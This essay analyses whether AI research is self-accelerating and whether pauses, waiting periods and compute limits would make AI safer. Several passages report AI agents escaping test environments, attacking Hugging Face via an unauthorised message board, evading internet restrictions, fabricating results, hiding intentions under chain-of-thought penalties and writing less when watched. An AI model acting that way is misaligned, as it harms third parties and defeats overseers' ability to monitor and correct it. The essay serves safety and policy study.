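METR calculated that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled, but the output of its staff seems to have grown much more. Some of the extra work was useful but didn't advance AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error in Anthropic's software. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on them without Claude, so they didn't bring the next model four years closer.

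Even when extra research labour does advance AI, the pace of progress grows less than the labour does. By Forethought's figure, each doubling of research labour makes software improve 23% faster, so quadrupling it makes software improve only about 1.5 times as fast. Forethought also assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more computing power. If that half continues at its old pace, AI progress as a whole speeds up by only about 25%. METR's figure is much higher. Extra chips may explain part of the difference, or the 23% may be too low.

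Cunningham and colleagues used the staff poll to estimate whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimated that doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Software efficiency and research effort, counting both people and chips, had each roughly tripled every year, so they took r to be about 1. At that value, the loop can sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which means each point must increase effort by about 15%.

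Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If that made researchers four times as productive, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. The real gain was probably smaller, because staff tend to overestimate their own productivity and their labour is only one part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

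But this conclusion depends heavily on the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. If that figure is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the average gain of 9% per point would be enough. The average may also understate recent gains. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four raised it by 19%, which is above even the original threshold.

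### How to settle the question

The companies already have much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They also ask what share of technical advances comes from AI. No public figures exist for what companies spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, without giving the starting share.

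An experiment could show whether chips will hold AI researchers back. A company could give similar teams the same goal, such as training a model to a certain score with as little computing as possible, and randomly vary their resources:

| | Normal computing power | Four times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal number of AI agents** | Comparison group | Shows the value of more experiments |
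| **Four times as many agents** | Shows the value of more thinking | Shows the value of both together |

If adding agents alone helped nearly as much as adding both agents and computing power, a chip shortage would be unlikely to stop an explosion. If extra agents helped only when they also had more computing power, the sceptics would probably be right. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment of this kind and accept that it would be expensive, though using AI instead of human researchers would make it cheaper. The company would also have to test the winning methods on a much larger model, since some methods work only at small scale.

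To estimate r, the teams would have to continue through several doublings of efficiency, so that the company could see how much more work each doubling took than the last. To learn how much a smarter model contributes, the company could give a newer model to half the teams. Anthropic could do this easily at the end of its 14-day waiting period, by giving some teams the new model on day 15 and others a month later.

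Even a good measurement might not hold for more capable models. Ord points out that results from a limited range of abilities can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns could get better or worse beyond that range. If r is close to 1, a small error would also reverse the prediction. Companies would therefore have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models and publish the results before automated research moved on to the next.

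## Would slowing down make AI safer?

Developers could slow AI down without first settling whether automated research would keep accelerating. But the extra time would make AI safer only if researchers had something useful to do with it and the delay was long enough for them to do it. If only one company slows down, its rivals may take the lead.

### What researchers could do with the time

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 but is worthwhile now, because today's models fail in the ways that worry safety researchers. Models in 2023 could hardly deceive anyone, so nobody could study how to prevent deception. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or making up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause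 investigations*. METR wants outside investigators to find the causes of the worst incidents by rerunning the models involved and examining their training data.

Current models also show where training goes wrong. A model rewarded for good behaviour in training can still behave badly in new situations. Developers can also rely on what a model has learned about good behaviour from human writing, but intense training on hard problems can teach it to reason its way around its principles. 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！* (roughly, "Recursive self-improvement is really here!") reports that Pachocki discusses both weaknesses. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke many others.

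But a pause can also come too early, as the history of chain-of-thought monitoring shows. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model's bad thoughts can teach it to hide its intentions. Researchers couldn't have learned this if developers had paused in spring 2023, because OpenAI didn't get its first convincing results with models that reason in words until the middle of that year.

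Stronger models have since made the same method less reliable. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised that it was in a test about half the time. When testers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. A model may therefore be most useful for safety research when it is capable enough to have a dangerous fault but not yet capable of hiding it. If so, pausing before that stage would waste time, and waiting until after it to pause would make the fault harder to find.

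The best time to pause probably differs from one fault to another. Suppose ten faults could cause a catastrophe, and six appear in today's models, two will first appear in the next generation and two in the one after. A 12-month pause now would help researchers with only six of them. If developers instead paused for four months after each of the three generations, researchers would have less time at first but could study all ten.

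For similar reasons, felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* prefers limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that time is more valuable late in a takeoff, partly because smarter AI could help with the research. But waiting for the ideal moment is risky, because a government might change its mind, or people might agree that AI had reached a milestone only after it had passed a more dangerous one. The project's members disagree about whether to slow down sharply now, though they all want to try moderate limits.

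Christiano, who argued for years that takeoff would probably be slow, now wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, developers have no time to wait for more informative models.

### Whether people act on warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They were trying to do well on the test, and nobody had asked them to attack anyone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI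 agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thought the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

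Others find such language misleading. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without volition. The disagreement matters more for predicting what AI might do later than for judging the companies' precautions, which failed regardless of what caused the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI slowed its research in August. Its September pause came after another agent got around the company's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot, and seems to have been a response to that failure. Soon afterwards, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to set up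 a joint safety standards body by early 2027.

These are real changes, but OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the attack. Rodriguez reports that the testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. OpenAI thus held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had known faults, but released GPT-6 Astra while its safety was unclear. Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Companies may respond less readily to a danger that doesn't also make their product worse.

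Governments did less. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House did set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Members of Congress proposed bills, including one that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. But companies still didn't have to report AI incidents, as Representative Suhas Subramanyam complains in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

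The response was also slow compared with a fast takeoff. OpenAI's agents had been breaking into systems for about two months before they reached Hugging Face, and nobody had realised what they were doing. METR published its findings in late August, and Anthropic adopted its 14-day waiting period in November. About six months passed between the first break-ins and this one company's new rule, by which time a six-month takeoff would have been over.

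Even the investigators had too little time. OpenAI limited their work to the week of the attack and let them into its offices for only a few days. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to analyse it. They found that Sol too readily accepted the agents' explanations, and they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. Slower development would give investigators time to check more of the evidence themselves before the next generation of models arrived.

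### How much delay the measures would buy

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 how long several measures would delay two milestones. The earlier milestone is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can do all AI research, and the later one is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to the earlier milestone | Delay to the later milestone |
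|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the medians of wide ranges, so the true delays could be much shorter or longer. Lifland also assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so companies could still use small improvements immediately, and the delay would probably be shorter.

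The estimates are far below the 12 to 18 months that six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to, because companies keep working with older models during each wait. If better models double the speed of research every six months, a company whose models are always 90 days old would work at about 71% of the speed it could otherwise reach. If the speed doubles every three months, it would work at about half. With a 14-day wait, the figures are 95% and 90%. The same wait therefore slows a company more as research accelerates, which helps explain why the later milestone is delayed more than the earlier one.

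Two months could still be a substantial gain if the milestones are close, and Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to do all AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and for that Congress would need to require a longer wait or combine the wait with other limits.

A six-week delay to pretraining, like the one Anthropic announced, would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The delay happens once, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model. During the delay, the company also keeps looking for better methods and improving its existing models, and it can use what researchers have learned when pretraining begins.

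The way forecasters model AI progress probably makes this delay look shorter than it would be. The AI Futures Project's standard model uses this formula:

Effective computing power = all computing power spent on training so far × current software efficiency

Suppose a company has spent 100 units of computing power on training, then stops training until its software is twice as efficient. The formula raises its total from 100 to 200, as if all the old training had used the new software. But the company gains nothing until it trains a model with the new software. Lifland accepts that the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

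*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* corrects this problem and examines a much harsher measure. It estimates that takeoff would be about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times, if a company had only a tenth of its usual computing power for experiments, automated researchers and training. A six-month takeoff would then last about three years.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also finds that AI progress, measured by the length of the tasks AI can complete, depends heavily on computing power. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of task length, so if task length now doubles every six months, it would instead double every year. But the model assumes that better software requires more computing power for experiments, which rules out an intelligence explosion from software alone. If automated researchers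 can replace many experiments with careful thought, a limit on chips would slow them less. A limit that ended suddenly could also create a compute overhang.

### How far behind the followers are

A country or company that slows down alone can lose its lead, so the size of that lead limits how much time it can gain. The estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* vary partly because they measure different things.

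| Gap | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Between leading American companies | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei |
| Between open models and the best closed ones | 3 to 6 months, in September 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Between Chinese and American models, by release date | About 7 months | ChinaTalk |
| The same, counting models that American companies haven't released | About 9 months | ChinaTalk |
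| The gap by release date if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American work | 13 to 14 months | ChinaTalk |

Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. On past trends, that alone would put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies make up around half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They can also use methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training data after it becomes cheaper. The gap may now be growing, and Tom's Hardware reports that it could reach nine months as American companies make distillation harder and the US government restricts access to chips.

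An American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they learn a lot from American ones. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. If the lead is six months, Chinese companies working alone would make six months of progress in a year, about half the American speed. American companies might therefore be able to slow to half speed without losing much of their lead, though Chinese companies could still learn from whatever American companies released.

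Going faster may not protect the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to stop a foreign state from stealing their models. If China can steal a model soon after its training ends, training the next one sooner gives the United States little advantage. Slowing capability research while improving security could even leave the United States further ahead.

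But a year may not be enough. In the group's example of a takeoff with a 75% risk of losing control of AI, careful regulation keeps the United States ahead of China but reduces the risk only to about 40%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they help explain why the group still wants an international agreement.

Politicians may also refuse to give up any of the lead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Rodriguez reports in *China's AI runs on American chips* that David Sacks said the United States was six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". By that reasoning, a larger lead would only give the country more to lose. The government would have to decide in advance how much of a lead it was willing to give up, and for what safety work.

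### When only one company slows down

Competition within the United States limits the possible delay even more. If a company two months ahead stops and its rivals carry on at the same speed, it delays the most advanced AI by at most two months. If a company that is level with or behind a rival stops, it may cause no delay.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which left Anthropic with a clear lead. Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic hold back its own largest new models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. By the end of November, both companies had released stronger models. OpenAI's decision kept a faulty model from users but had little visible effect on the pace of the industry.

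This weakness is central to the argument over whether careful companies should stop unilaterally. Scott Alexander supports a worldwide pause but doubts that it will happen. If it doesn't, he argues, safety will depend on people at the leading companies who care about alignment, and campaigns for them to stop or resign would remove those people. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz replies that public resignations plainly work. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is some evidence for this, since Alberto credits it with helping to bring safety concerns into the mainstream. But more than two months later, Amodei was still asking Congress for a law.

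Amodei believes that a company can influence its rivals by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Soon after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI did too, which fits his account.

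Amodei accepts that leading gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. That is a bad trade if those practices are still inadequate, as he believes.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives a historical example of each outcome. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists helped to keep new DNA research from advancing faster than their understanding of its risks. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. AI companies are closer to Boeing's position because they compete for customers and investors. Restraint may spread among them when it requires little sacrifice, as with evaluators, but when a company holds back a valuable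 model, its rivals have a reason not to do the same. If OpenAI or Google adopted a waiting period before any law required one, that would be better evidence for Amodei's view.

### Checking that others have slowed down

A company will find it easier to slow down if it can confirm its rivals are doing the same. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier well enough to control how fast it advances. This is a serious problem for limits on capability, because companies could disagree about the tests or train models to do badly on them. Inspectors could more easily check how much computing power a company uses for research, or when it first used a new model.

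The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside American companies, backed by the government, could enforce such limits, though the auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capability research. The group proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from computing power reserved for safety. A company that used this computing power for capability research would then pay the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors. But companies might avoid testing safety methods on their best systems, because publishing the work could reveal how those systems function.

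Checking another country is harder because its government could help to hide data centres or tamper with monitoring equipment. Inspectors might need devices that monitor the traffic between chips, which developers would have to design and test in advance. But *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Governments could therefore count many of the chips before they reached a data centre.

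In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to develop verification technology now, even though they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. Their caution is reasonable, and better verification would reduce one of the main drawbacks, which is that careful developers fall behind those who cheat.

For a slowdown to work, inspectors would have to find most of the chips, though not all of them. Suppose two countries agree to stop improving AI for three years, and one secretly keeps a tenth of its research computing power running. If a tenfold cut makes progress six times slower, the cheating country would gain about six months of normal progress, roughly the current American lead over China.
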